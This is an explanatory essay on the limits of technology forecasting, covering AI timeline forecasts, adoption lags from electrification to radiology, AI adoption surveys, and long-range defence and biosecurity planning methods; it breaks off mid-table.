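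The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, has moved its dates both later and earlier, which suggests that a few months of new data can shift such forecasts by years. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described AI taking over coding in early 2027 and far surpassing people within about a year. At the end of 2025, the group published a new model that put fully automated coding about three years later than its earlier model had. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead then estimated that METR's time horizon was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months, faster than its average since 2019.

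### Have the experts been too cautious?

Expert panels have recently underestimated how well AI systems would do on tests. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and specialists how likely an AI system was to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters gave it a 2.3 per cent chance and the specialists 8.6 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. The institute later found that, across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of about 10 per cent, and specialists about 25 per cent.

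Its 2026 panel may be making the same mistake. The institute wrote that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert still substantially underestimates progress.

The AI researchers' forecast for mathematics also now looks much too late. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, their combined forecast was that AI would take another 22 years, until about 2045, to prove theorems publishable in top mathematical journals. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by one of its models, many with proofs that a computer can check. OpenAI warned that results without such proofs could contain errors, and mathematicians have yet to review most of them.

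These misses are a good reason to move forecasts for similar tests earlier. They are a weaker reason to move AGI forecasts earlier by the same amount, because benchmarks consist of well-defined problems with checkable answers, and most jobs do not. AI forecasters have also predicted progress too early. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, expected that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do.

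## Why technical trends do not fix the date or size of their effects

A forecaster who correctly predicts the year AGI arrives still has to work out when it will change medicine, jobs or living standards, and by how much. There are several steps between a technical result and a change in society, and a trend in chips or test scores covers only the first step.

### From capability to effect

An AI system that reads chest X-rays as accurately as a doctor in a test has shown a capability. To turn it into a reliable product, its makers have to get it working on other hospitals' machines and on blurred images, and someone has to accept liability for its mistakes. Then hospitals have to buy it and doctors have to use it.

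Even at that point, the gain may be small. If doctors still read every image themselves, the hospital has added a cost and saved little time, so it has to reorganise who does what. Meanwhile, insurers change what they pay for, regulators set conditions, rival hospitals copy the idea, and doctors order more scans because scans are quicker. A national effect on health or costs appears only after much of the sector has gone through this, and its size depends on how much of the sector's work was reading X-rays.

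A technology can stall at any of these steps. Dictation software was accurate before 2009, for instance, but most people kept typing.

### How the delays add up

Suppose a forecaster knows for certain that some capability will arrive in 2030. The delays in this table are invented. The last column gives the typical error (one standard deviation) in each estimate.

| Step | Expected delay | Typical error |
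|---|---|---|
| Capability | arrives in 2030 | none |
| Reliable product | 3 years | 2 years |
| Adoption by most firms | 8 years | 4 years |
| Reorganised work | 7 years | 4 years |
| Responses by rivals and regulators | 2 years | 2 years |
| Total | 20 years | 6.3 years |

If the errors are independent, their squares add up to 40, so the combined error is the square root of 40, or about 6.3 years. The forecaster should expect the full effect in about 2050, with roughly a two-in-three chance that it comes between 2044 and 2056. If one cause, such as a shortage of skilled staff, slows every step, the errors add up directly to 12 years and the range widens to 2038–2062. Real steps also overlap, which would shorten the total.

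Better technical forecasts hardly reduce the total error. If the forecaster had been uncertain about the 2030 date by three years, the total error would have been 7.0 years instead of 6.3.

When we forecast the size of an effect by multiplying several estimates, their errors multiply too. Suppose AI halves the time needed for a task that takes up 20 per cent of an industry's working hours, and 40 per cent of the industry uses AI for that task. This saves 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 4 per cent of the industry's hours. If each of the three estimates is one and a half times the true figure, the forecast saving is about 3.4 times the true saving.

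### Electric factories

Factory electrification is a well-studied case of a long delay. According to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*, Thomas Edison built power stations in New York and London in 1881, and electric motors were driving factory machines about two years later. But *The Dynamo and the Computer*, by the economic historian Paul David (1990), reports that in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the power driving American factory machinery, and only 3 per cent of homes had electric light. Both shares took about two more decades to reach half.

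David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, explain why factory owners waited to rebuild for electric power. Factories had been designed around a steam engine that turned long overhead shafts, and scrapping plants that still worked did not pay. Many owners added electric motors to the old system, with each motor turning a shaft for a group of machines.

The larger gains came when every machine had its own motor. Walls no longer had to support heavy shafts, so firms could build lighter, single-storey factories and arrange machines in the order of the work. They could also change one section without stopping the rest. The prices charged by regional electricity companies also fell substantially only after about 1914.

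Once firms reorganised, the effect was quick and broad. Electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50 per cent in 1919 to nearly 80 per cent in 1929. Total factor productivity in American manufacturing had grown by less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades. In the 1920s it grew by more than 5 per cent a year, and growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main industry groups.

David and Wright attribute the productivity surge to changes in the labour market as well as to electricity. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and by the 1920s hourly industrial wages were 50 to 70 per cent higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers responded by hiring more carefully and keeping workers longer, which suited the new factories. An engineer in 1900 with a perfect forecast of electric motors would have missed the date of the surge, because it also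 depended on a world war and immigration law.

### Are adoption lags shrinking?

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimated how long 15 technologies took to arrive in 166 countries. On average, they arrived 45 years after invention, and the lag was shorter for newer technologies. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) extended the method to 31 technologies and found an average lag of 41 years.

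| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag before arrival in a country |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical cotton spinning | 1779 | 117 years |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 years |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 years |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 years |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 years |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 years |

Lags have clearly shortened, as Kurzweil says, but much more slowly than his forecast implies. Across all 31 technologies, the lag falls by about 1.1 per cent for each later year of invention, so it halves about every 62 years. If the pace of change doubled every decade at this step too, the lag would halve every ten years. Kurzweil's own figures also show a slower decline than that. In his 2005 book, he charted how long inventions took to reach a quarter of Americans. The time fell from 46 years for electricity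 to seven for the Web, halving about every 43 years.

For technologies invented after 1990, Fink and colleagues find a much steeper fall of 5.7 per cent a year, which would halve the lag every twelve years. But this group contains only three generations of mobile networks. Operators could build each generation partly on the masts and customers of the previous one, and the data count everyone within range of a signal, whether or not they use it. Recent technologies have also had less time to show long lags, since the data end in 2023 and no country could yet have a 30-year lag for a network invented in 2009.

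These lags measure how long a technology takes to arrive, and its effects can take much longer. Even after a technology arrived, developing economies on average used it only about half as intensively as advanced ones.

### A slow return and a fast one

When scientists announced the first draft of the human genome in June 2000, Francis Collins, who led the public project, predicted genetic diagnosis of diseases within ten years and the first treatments perhaps five years after that. Kurzweil had expected the full effects on medicine by 2020.

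The cost of sequencing then fell faster than the cost of computing, but medical benefits came slowly. In 2010 Nina Paynter and colleagues tested 101 genetic variants linked to heart disease, using data from about 19,000 women followed for twelve years. The variants did not improve predictions of who would fall ill, but asking about family history did. Common diseases usually involve many genes with tiny effects, along with diet, age and chance.

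Even when a single gene causes a disease, a treatment can take decades to follow the gene's discovery. Researchers identified the cystic fibrosis gene in 1989, but the first drug to correct the underlying defect did not reach American patients until 2012, and it helped only a few per cent of them. A combination suitable for about 90 per cent followed in 2019. Genome sequencing now guides the treatment of many cancers and helps doctors diagnose rare diseases, but these benefits are narrower and came later than Collins predicted.

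Vaccines against Covid-19 came much faster than most specialists expected. Chinese scientists published the genome of the virus in January 2020, and British regulators authorised the first fully tested vaccine on 2 December. The previous fastest vaccine, for mumps in the 1960s, took about four years to develop. In early 2020, critics called officials' forecasts of 12 to 18 months too optimistic. Researchers at Imperial College London later estimated that the vaccines prevented at least 14 million deaths in their first year.

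Most of the time saved came from the later steps. Governments bought doses before trials had finished, companies built production lines during the trials, and regulators reviewed results as they came in. Some of the usual delay therefore comes from money and rules, which people can change when they have a strong enough reason. But by 2020 researchers had already worked on messenger RNA vaccines for decades, and had published a key improvement in 2005.

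### Ten years of AI in radiology

In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that hospitals should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years, or ten at most. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, reports that the number of active radiologists in the United States has since grown by about 10 per cent. Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* adds that American training programmes in diagnostic radiology offered a record 1,208 places in 2025, and that average pay was 48 per cent higher than in 2015.

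Hinton was partly right about the technology. In 2017 an AI model called CheXNet detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists, and American regulators have since cleared more than 700 radiology models. Hinton later said he had been talking only about image analysis.

The forecast failed mainly at the later steps. Most of the models handle only one question about one type of image. Their accuracy can drop by up to 20 percentage points on images from another hospital, and many developers had tested their models at only one hospital. American public health insurance pays for a reading only if a licensed doctor makes the final interpretation, and some malpractice insurers refuse to cover diagnoses that software makes alone.

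Reading images is also only part of the job. A study of three hospitals in 2012 found that it took up 36 per cent of radiologists' time. That is too low for a typical radiologist, because the study included specialists who operate on patients and counted time spent on meals. As a rough estimate based on that figure, if AI halved the reading time, it would free 18 per cent of the working day, and each radiologist could handle about 22 per cent more cases. Caseloads grew by 25 per cent between 2018 and early 2025, so rising demand could have used up all of that gain.

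Wide adoption of a technology does not guarantee a benefit, as computer-aided reading of mammograms shows. American regulators approved the software in 1998, Medicare began paying extra for its use in 2001, and by 2010 clinics used it for about 74 per cent of mammograms. But in a comparison of 43 clinics, those with the software carried out 20 per cent more biopsies and detected no more cancer. Medicare stopped the extra payment in 2018.

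Employment figures do not separate AI's effect on radiology jobs from other causes. An ageing population and wider insurance cover raised demand for scans, and without AI, hospitals might have needed even more radiologists. The figures do show that a forecast of what software can do was a poor guide to how many radiologists hospitals would employ.

### Can Amara's law be tested?

In the 1970s, Roy Amara, who headed the Institute for the Future, said that people tend to overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. This is now known as Amara's law. It fits electricity and the internet, and people often quote it as reassurance that a disappointing technology will matter later.

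Amara's law, as stated, is almost impossible to refute. Amara gave no length for the short run or the long run and did not say whose estimates he meant, so a defender can call any overestimate short-run and any underestimate long-run. People also remember the technologies that eventually succeeded and rarely cite those that didn't, such as supersonic airliners and nuclear-powered mining.

Researchers could test a stricter version by collecting numerical forecasts that the same people made in the same year for, say, five and thirty years ahead, including forecasts for technologies that failed. If the law holds, actual effects should mostly fall below the five-year forecasts and above the thirty-year ones. Outside computing, existing records give little support to the claim that people underestimate long-term effects. Kurzweil's predictions for 20 years ahead were too optimistic more often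 than those for ten, and many of the innovations Kahn and Wiener forecast had still not arrived after 33 years.

TechInformed describes a small test of AI adoption forecasts, in which the US Bureau of Economic Analysis compared how many businesses expected to be using AI in six months with how many then did. In the third quarter of 2023, businesses' answers implied that the share would grow by more than 25 per cent, but it grew by 14 per cent. By late 2025 the error had almost vanished. Just over 20 per cent expected to use AI, and just over 21 per cent did so two quarters later. These forecasts looked only six months ahead, so they don't show whether long-run adoption can be predicted.

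### How many firms use AI

The US Census Bureau has asked businesses about AI every two weeks since September 2023. It first asked whether they had used AI to produce goods or services, and the share saying yes rose from about 6 to 10 per cent in the year to September 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau widened the question to cover any business function, which raised the figure immediately, so the two series cannot be joined. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* shows that the figure on the new question rose from 17.3 per cent in November 2025 to 24.6 per cent in the survey that ended on 4 October 2026.

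Other surveys give far higher numbers than the Census survey, mostly because they count something else. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), an analysis for the Federal Reserve, compares the Census figures with one survey of individuals and another of business executives. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, also weights firms by their number of employees. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) plots the Census results by firm size.

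| What the figure counts | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI in any business function | September–October 2026 | 25% |
| The same, firms with 250 or more employees | October 2026 | 41% |
| The same, all firms weighted by employees | November 2025–January 2026 | 32% |
| Workers who use generative AI for their job | November 2025 | 41% |
| Workers who use it for their job every day | November 2025 | 12% |
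| Workers whose employer uses AI | November 2025 | 78% |

The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product by September 2026. That figure apparently comes from customers of the payments company Ramp, who may not be typical.

AI is spreading faster than electric power did. Factories took about twenty years to go from 5 per cent electric power to 50, while the share of firms the Census counts as AI users rose from about 4 per cent to 25 in three years, partly because the Census broadened its survey question. But a firm counts as a user if one employee asked a chatbot for help in the past two weeks, which is a far smaller commitment than rebuilding a factory around electric motors.

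Surveys of how deeply firms use AI support that caution. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports a survey of 2,473 small-business owners who had taken a Goldman Sachs training programme. Of these, 86 per cent used AI, but only 15 per cent had fully built it into their core operations. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 executives in four countries for *Firm Data on AI* (2026). Although 69 per cent of the firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. They expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent in total over the next three.

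There is a similar gap between the use of AI and its effect on profits. In *The state of AI in 2025*, published that November, the consultancy McKinsey found that 88 per cent of organisations regularly used AI in at least one business function, but only 39 per cent reported any effect on operating profit. The second figure does not measure the size of the effect.

### More code, little more software

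AI has advanced furthest in programming, and *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured how much its gains in writing code carry through to released software. The study followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing and managing code, and compared each one who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. With all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, developers saved 180 per cent more batches of code changes, but worked on 50 per cent more projects and published 30 per cent more releases, the finished versions that others can install.

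In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps has generally risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not. Either many of the extra apps are poor, or users need time to find the good ones, and the data do not show which. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to human bottlenecks. People still have to review code and decide what to release, and review cannot easily be replaced with more code. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between the two at 0.25, where zero would mean that extra code is useless without extra human work. A simplified version of their model gives code and human work equal weight:

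output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human work⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 comes from (0.25 − 1)/0.25. Code, human work and output all start at 1. If code rises to 2.8 and human work stays the same, output rises only to 1.24, and even unlimited code would raise it only to 1.26. This limit holds only as long as people have to do part of the work. If AI also took over the human share and raised it to 2.8, output would rise to 2.8 as well.

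### Young workers

The dispute over whether AI has already eliminated jobs centres on people just starting their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, published in August 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed jobs since late 2022, even though overall employment in the United States was still growing. They attribute this to AI replacing textbook knowledge, which is most of what beginners have to offer, more easily than experience.

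Their payroll data cover millions of workers, and they compared jobs within the same firm, so a general downturn at a company cannot explain the gap. Sceptics point out that hiring of junior programmers weakened in 2022, before many firms used generative AI, as interest rates rose and technology companies ended a hiring spree. Comparing jobs within firms cannot rule out a shock that hit junior technical jobs in particular.

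Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found no such effect in Danish records. They could rule out average effects larger than about 2 per cent on the earnings or hours of workers in occupations exposed to AI two years after ChatGPT's launch. The two findings could both be true, because firms can hire fewer beginners without changing the pay or hours of their existing staff. The Danish data also end before coding agents became common. The Stanford result is the best evidence so far of an effect on jobs, but it does not yet establish that AI is the cause.

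### Is AI a normal technology?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI's effects will arrive over decades, as electricity's did, because people, organisations and laws change slowly. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean that the effects will be small.

They see good reasons for the delay, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They cite a widely sold tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases when outside researchers checked it at a hospital. Nobody could have discovered this without trying the tool on real patients, and a more intelligent system would still need such trials.

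Others expect AI to remove many of these delays. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted AI systems that work like a remote colleague. A firm has to redesign its work around an ordinary tool, but it could give such a system an account and a list of tasks, as it would a new employee. Developers can copy software at almost no cost, whereas factories needed new buildings to make full use of electric motors. Aschenbrenner thought firms might still be learning to use earlier tools when these systems arrived, in which case the economic effect could be sudden.

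Some effects have already occurred without slow reorganisation. Chegg, an American company that sold homework help, lost almost half its market value in one day in May 2023, after it said that students were turning to ChatGPT. Its customers could leave without reorganising anything. In October 2025 the company announced that it would cut 45 per cent of its staff. Machines also make more than 90 per cent of content moderation decisions at Facebook and Instagram, according to Works in Progress.

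Both positions have a gap. An AI colleague would need no new factory, but it would still lack a medical licence, and drugs it designed would still need trials. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on historical cases, such as the electric motor, in which the technology could not help with its own adoption, but a sufficiently capable AI system might plan the new workflow and train the staff. Fisher and Severini argue that such disputes depend less on technical facts than on how people interpret the history of technology and what time frame they have in mind.

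In a joint article in Asterisk magazine in late 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and members of the *AI 2027* team agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until a strong form of AGI existed, and that such an AGI, once deployed, would not be a normal technology. Much of the disagreement between the two camps is therefore about when, or whether, strong AGI will arrive.

Small effects today fit both views, so current adoption and profit figures cannot show which is right. The clearest test would be work that AI can do from start to finish without a licence or new equipment. Software is the most likely first case. Aschenbrenner's view implies that once AI systems can write, check and release programs to a professional standard, finished software per human developer should rise almost as fast as code does, probably within a year or two. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, finished software should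 lag far behind code for many years while firms settle who is responsible and what customers want.

Demirer and colleagues found that code changes rose 180 per cent while releases rose 30 per cent. Repeating the measurements could show whether this gap persists, but explaining it would also require independent tests of whether AI can review and release code. Without those tests, a persistent gap might mean only that the systems are not yet good enough.

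## Security and policy planning under such forecasts

Officials often have to decide what to fund, buy or forbid years before they can see a technology's effects. In April 2003 the Science Committee of the US House of Representatives asked Kurzweil and three other witnesses how anyone could anticipate the effects of nanotechnology, which is engineering at scales of about 1 to 100 nanometres (a human hair is about 100,000 nanometres wide). According to the hearing record, *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (House Committee on Science, 2003), the chairman, Sherwood Boehlert, thought social consequences were the hardest effects to predict and even harder to prevent, but he did not consider that a reason to do nothing.

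### Kurzweil's advice to government

Kurzweil told the committee that electronic and mechanical devices were shrinking by a factor of 5.6 in each dimension every decade, so most technology would be nanotechnology by the 2020s. At that rate, parts would become 31 times smaller in each dimension over twenty years. In the next two decades, the spacing between transistors on leading computer chips shrank only about fivefold, and most cars, buildings and household goods are still made of ordinary parts.

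Kurzweil thought engineered viruses were a more immediate danger than tiny machines. He wanted the government to make defences such as antiviral drugs a much higher priority, and he complained that safety rules slow the scientists who develop these defences but not the terrorists.

In a 2005 lecture, published as *How We Can Manage Our Way Through the Intertwined Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2006), Kurzweil called for a "Manhattan style project" on biological defences. Laboratories would read a new virus's genome within days and then design a drug that used RNA interference, which switches off chosen genes with short pieces of RNA. He also wanted vaccines to be developed faster and produced without chicken eggs. In November 2005 President George W. Bush announced a $7 billion programme that included parts of this proposal. In a talk at the end of that month, published by the Council on Foreign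 Relations as *An Exponentially Expanding Future From Exponentially Shrinking Technology* (2005), Kurzweil called the programme a good start but "too small by a factor of 10".

The Covid-19 pandemic supported Kurzweil's case for spending on defences against viruses more than it supported his choice of RNA interference. That technique produced no drug in time to help, while messenger RNA vaccines saved millions of lives. In 2020 the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated that the pandemic would cost the United States about $16 trillion, including the value of lives lost. The extra $63 billion that Kurzweil wanted would have paid for itself if it had prevented 0.4 per cent of that loss. The case for this spending does not depend on his forecast of accelerating progress, because natural viruses cause pandemics anyway.

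Kurzweil's advice on weapons depended more on his forecasts. An audience member at the Council said Congress wanted a third of the Air Force's aircraft and a third of the Army's vehicles to be unmanned by 2015. Kurzweil expected the change to come faster than officially planned, and thought the Joint Strike Fighter, now called the F-35, would be the last major crewed fighter. By 2012 drones made up almost a third of American military aircraft, but most were small models that soldiers launch by hand. The Army's combat vehicles still had crews in 2015, and in 2025 the US government ordered another crewed fighter, the F-47.

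Kurzweil also thought that most government policy relied on linear models. His example was the debate over Social Security, the American state pension. Officials assumed that life expectancy would rise slightly and the economy would grow by 1.7 per cent a year, and they expected the pension reserves to run out in 2042. Constant percentage growth is exponential, so his real objection was that the rate was too low. In 2025 the fund's trustees expected the reserves to run out in 2034, eight years earlier, partly because a deep recession and slow wage growth had reduced the fund's income.

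### The dispute with Bill Joy

Bill Joy, then chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, drew the opposite policy conclusion from much the same forecasts. In his essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (Wired, April 2000), he argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons, because their products might copy themselves and small groups could make them without rare materials or large factories. Joy proposed relinquishment, giving up the most dangerous technologies and the search for the knowledge behind them.

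Kurzweil accepted the dangers and said he usually ended up defending Joy against people who called them impossible. He rejected a general ban because nanotechnology was advancing on hundreds of fronts, and because the techniques that might cure cancer could also help a terrorist build a virus. He argued that only a totalitarian government could enforce such a ban. Under a ban, he said, the work would continue in secret, and responsible scientists would lose the knowledge they needed for defence.

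His view has some historical support. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and then ran a huge secret programme to develop them. But most countries gave these weapons up, so a ban can reduce a danger without eliminating it.

A narrow ban also avoids much of Kurzweil's objection, and he came to support some restraint himself. In October 2005 he and Joy wrote an article in the New York Times criticising the publication of the genome of the 1918 influenza virus. In December 2024, 38 scientists writing in *Science* proposed a similarly narrow limit that would let other biological research continue. They urged researchers not to create mirror bacteria, which would consist of mirror-image versions of life's molecules and might escape immune defences.

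Kurzweil's main reason for optimism was the fight against computer viruses. He told Congress that an unregulated industry had kept them to a nuisance, often releasing new defences within hours. In 2017, however, one malicious program disrupted hospitals across England and another caused about $10 billion of damage worldwide. The comparison also understates how hard it is to defend against biological viruses. Companies can restore a computer from a backup, but even the Covid vaccines, developed in record time, took most of a year. Kurzweil replied to such objections that society would respond far more seriously to a lethal threat. Society did respond more seriously to Covid in 2020, but only after the virus had spread.

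Kurzweil admitted that better defences might not work against a hostile AI more intelligent than people. His best suggestion was to develop AI within an open, democratic society so that it would absorb good values, though he granted that this was not foolproof.

### A timetable for nanotechnology

In March 2007 the Joint Economic Committee, which advises Congress on the economy, published *Nanotechnology*, a report that assigned dates to stages in the technology's development. The first four stages came from Mihail Roco, who had led the coordination of federal nanotechnology research. The committee added a possible fifth, citing Kurzweil. Foresight Institute's *Visionary congressional report on nanotechnology* names Joseph V. Kennedy, a senior economist at the committee, as the report's apparent author.

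| Stage | Dates | Example | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive nanostructures | 2000–2005 | Transparent sunscreen, stain-resistant clothing | On sale by 2005 |
| Active nanostructures | 2005–2010 | Particles that seek out cancer cells and release a drug | Experimental in 2010 |
| Systems of nanosystems | 2010–2015 | Scattered "smart dust" that detects people | Prototypes, but no general use |
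| Molecular nanosystems | 2015–2020 | Devices that roam the body and repair DNA | None by 2020 |
| The Singularity | 2020 and beyond | Machines make discoveries too complex for people | No sudden break in 2020, though AI now does some research |

The only stage that arrived on time had already ended when the study came out. Some of the later goals are being met by other means. In 2025, for example, doctors in Philadelphia reported that they had used fatty nanoparticles to carry a gene-editing molecule into a baby's liver, where it corrected a single faulty gene. The treatment repaired DNA inside the body, but it is far from a device that patrols the body.

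The committee's introduction placed the singularity around the middle of the century, but its timetable showed that stage starting in 2020. The committee also wrote that every exponential curve eventually reaches almost infinite growth, although an exponential grows at a constant percentage rate.

A reader in 2007 could have checked the timetable against the committee's estimate that a discovery takes 10 to 12 years to become a product. Products due between 2015 and 2020 would need discoveries made between about 2003 and 2010. The committee thought the first of these discoveries were starting to emerge, but it had no working model of a machine that could travel through the body and repair cells. Its warning that daily life would change more slowly than science has proved more accurate than its dates.

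### Why planners need more than a trend

Kurzweil defended long-range forecasting at the Council with an analogy to gases. Physicists can predict the pressure of a gas even though nobody can predict the path of one molecule. In the same way, he said, he could forecast the price of computing without knowing which company or wireless standard would win. Such forecasts are hard to plan with because planners usually have to make decisions about particular technologies, not overall trends. An army has to choose a particular vehicle, and a regulator has to write rules for particular products.

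Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, argued in "Driving in the Dark" that planners should expect their long-term forecasts to fail and prepare for it. His main reason was that major weapons take decades to develop, and the armed forces then keep ships for about 30 years and aircraft for more than 20.

Suppose engineers begin a design in 2000, deliver it in 2015 and expect it to serve until 2035. The table shows how much technical change the design must survive, measured in years of progress at the 2000 rate. The three cases assume that the rate of progress doubles smoothly every decade, stays the same, or halves every decade.

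| Years after 2000 | Doubling | Steady | Halving | Doubling total divided by halving total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 14 | 10 | 7 | 2 |
| 20 | 43 | 20 | 11 | 4 |
| 35 | 149 | 35 | 13 | 11 |

If the rate of progress halves every decade, total progress over *T* years equals 14.43 × (1 − 2^(−T/10)) years of progress at the starting rate. If the rate doubles every decade instead, the total is 2^(T/10) times as large, so the range of possible futures grows exponentially with the planning period. A planner who shortens that period from 35 years to ten reduces the range from about elevenfold to twofold without any improvement in forecasting.

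Planners who knew the correct total would still not know when a particular threat will appear. Danzig considers it harder to predict when something will happen than what will happen. Some investors foresaw the collapse of American house prices in the 2000s but lost money because they could not tell when it would come. Europeans had discussed a great war for decades before 1914, yet the historian Niall Ferguson found that bond prices did not fall significantly in the weeks after the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand. Kurzweil's own predictions also went wrong most often on timing.

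An opponent can make a correct forecast obsolete. If an army builds vehicles to withstand one kind of bomb, its enemies have a reason to build another kind. Forecasts of computer prices face no such opponent, so a good record in making them gives little reason for confidence in forecasts about war.

A defence plan also needs several forecasts to be right at once, including those for technology, the economy, domestic politics, foreign politics and the nature of warfare. If each has an independent 80 per cent chance of being right, all five will be right only 33 per cent of the time. Danzig illustrates how small causes can matter with the badly designed ballot paper used in Palm Beach County, Florida, in 2000. About 2,000 people voted for the wrong candidate by mistake, in a state that decided the presidency by 537 votes. Danzig doubts that Al Gore would have invaded Iraq if he had won. This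 is a guess, but no defence planner in 1990 could have allowed for the ballot paper.

### Armoured vehicles and pathogen detectors

The American M1 Abrams tank shows the risk of designing for one predicted war. Engineers built it to fight Soviet tanks on the plains of central Germany. In Iraq and Afghanistan it used more fuel than the army could easily deliver, and it is too heavy for most bridges in developing countries. In 2005 Kurzweil told the Council that the inside of an Abrams was probably safer than the streets of New York, but Danzig considered tanks, and especially armoured personnel carriers, vulnerable to bombs buried in roads.

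Roadside bombs caused between 50 and 80 per cent of American deaths in Iraq from mid-2005 to early 2008. All the main types of bomb had appeared by 2005, but the Pentagon took more than two years to act on a request for MRAPs, vehicles with better protection against mines. Military leaders worried that these tall vehicles would tip over, and many hoped that the wars they were useful in would soon end.

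A faster decision would probably have helped more than better long-range forecasting. South Africa had used mine-resistant vehicles since the 1970s, so the threat and a possible answer were known before the Pentagon acted. Moving quickly was also expensive, as the United States spent more than $40 billion on MRAPs and later scrapped or gave away many of them. In 2012 the economists Chris Rohlfs and Ryan Sullivan argued that the vehicles protected soldiers little better than cheaper ones with medium armour, a claim the Pentagon disputed.

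Danzig's second case is detecting biological attacks. American detectors sampled the air for a fixed list of dangerous microbes. An attacker who altered a microbe, or made a new one, could evade them. Officials responded by making the list longer, which helps only if they guess correctly which microbes to add.

Danzig proposed looking for illness instead. Police officers and firefighters would give blood samples after their shifts, and laboratories would test them for signs of infection before symptoms began. If many people showed the same unusual signs, location records from their vehicles would reveal where they had been exposed. Drugs often have to reach victims within 48 hours, so a few days of extra warning could save many lives.

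Planners could use this system without knowing which microbe an attacker will choose, but the tests would have to be cheap and accurate. If a city tested 10,000 healthy workers a day and 1 per cent of the results were wrong, it would have 100 false positives a day and would have to find a real attack among them. Danzig thought the method would be feasible within a decade. Fifteen years later, no country routinely screens its emergency workers this way, so his technical forecast was also too optimistic.

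### Planning for many futures

Instead of a single forecast, planners often use a small set of scenarios, which are detailed stories about different ways the future might go. Peter Schwartz and his colleagues made the method well known at the oil company Shell in the 1980s, and the government of Singapore later adopted it. Scenarios help people question their assumptions and notice early signs of change. But three or four stories cannot cover all the possibilities, and planners may choose the one that suits their existing budget.

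Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation developed a more systematic method, robust decision making, in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). It is designed for deep uncertainty, in which analysts do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or how to value the outcomes. Analysts first list several possible policies. A computer then calculates how each would perform under thousands of combinations of assumptions about, for example, growth, prices and technology.

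For each future, the analysts calculate a policy's regret, which is how much worse it does than the best available policy for that future. They look for a policy with low regret across most futures, even if another would do better in the most likely one. They then identify the conditions in which the policy fails, change it to cope with them and test it again.

In 2012 the US Bureau of Reclamation published a study of the Colorado River that used this approach. It found that the water supply was most at risk if the river's long-term flow fell below about 18.5 cubic kilometres a year and the flow during an eight-year drought averaged less than about 16. Water managers can measure the flow each year and prepare as it approaches these levels, even though they cannot predict what it will be in 2050.

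Testing a strategy against many simulated futures works best where analysts understand how the system behaves. Hydrologists know how reservoirs fill, but nobody has an equally good model of how AI will change warfare. If the model is wrong, running more futures through it only repeats the error. Danzig adds that scenarios can test a strategy but cannot supply one, so planners still need better options to test.

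### What flexibility costs

Suppose a fixed design costs 100, and a replacement costs another 100 if the forecast behind it fails. An adaptable design costs 130 and works either way. If the forecast has a probability *p* of being right, the fixed design costs on average

100 + 100 × (1 − p) = 200 − 100p

The fixed design's average cost is 130 when *p* is 0.7, so the adaptable design is cheaper whenever the forecast has less than a 70 per cent chance of being right. At the 45 per cent success rate of Kahn and Wiener's technology forecasts, the fixed design would cost 155 on average. At the 76 per cent that Kott and Perconti reported for military technology, it would cost 124, less than the adaptable design. But if the design depends on three independent forecasts, each with a 76 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all three are right is only 44 per cent.

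Robust decision making reaches a choice without the probability.

| Design | Cost if the forecast is right | Cost if it is wrong | Largest regret |
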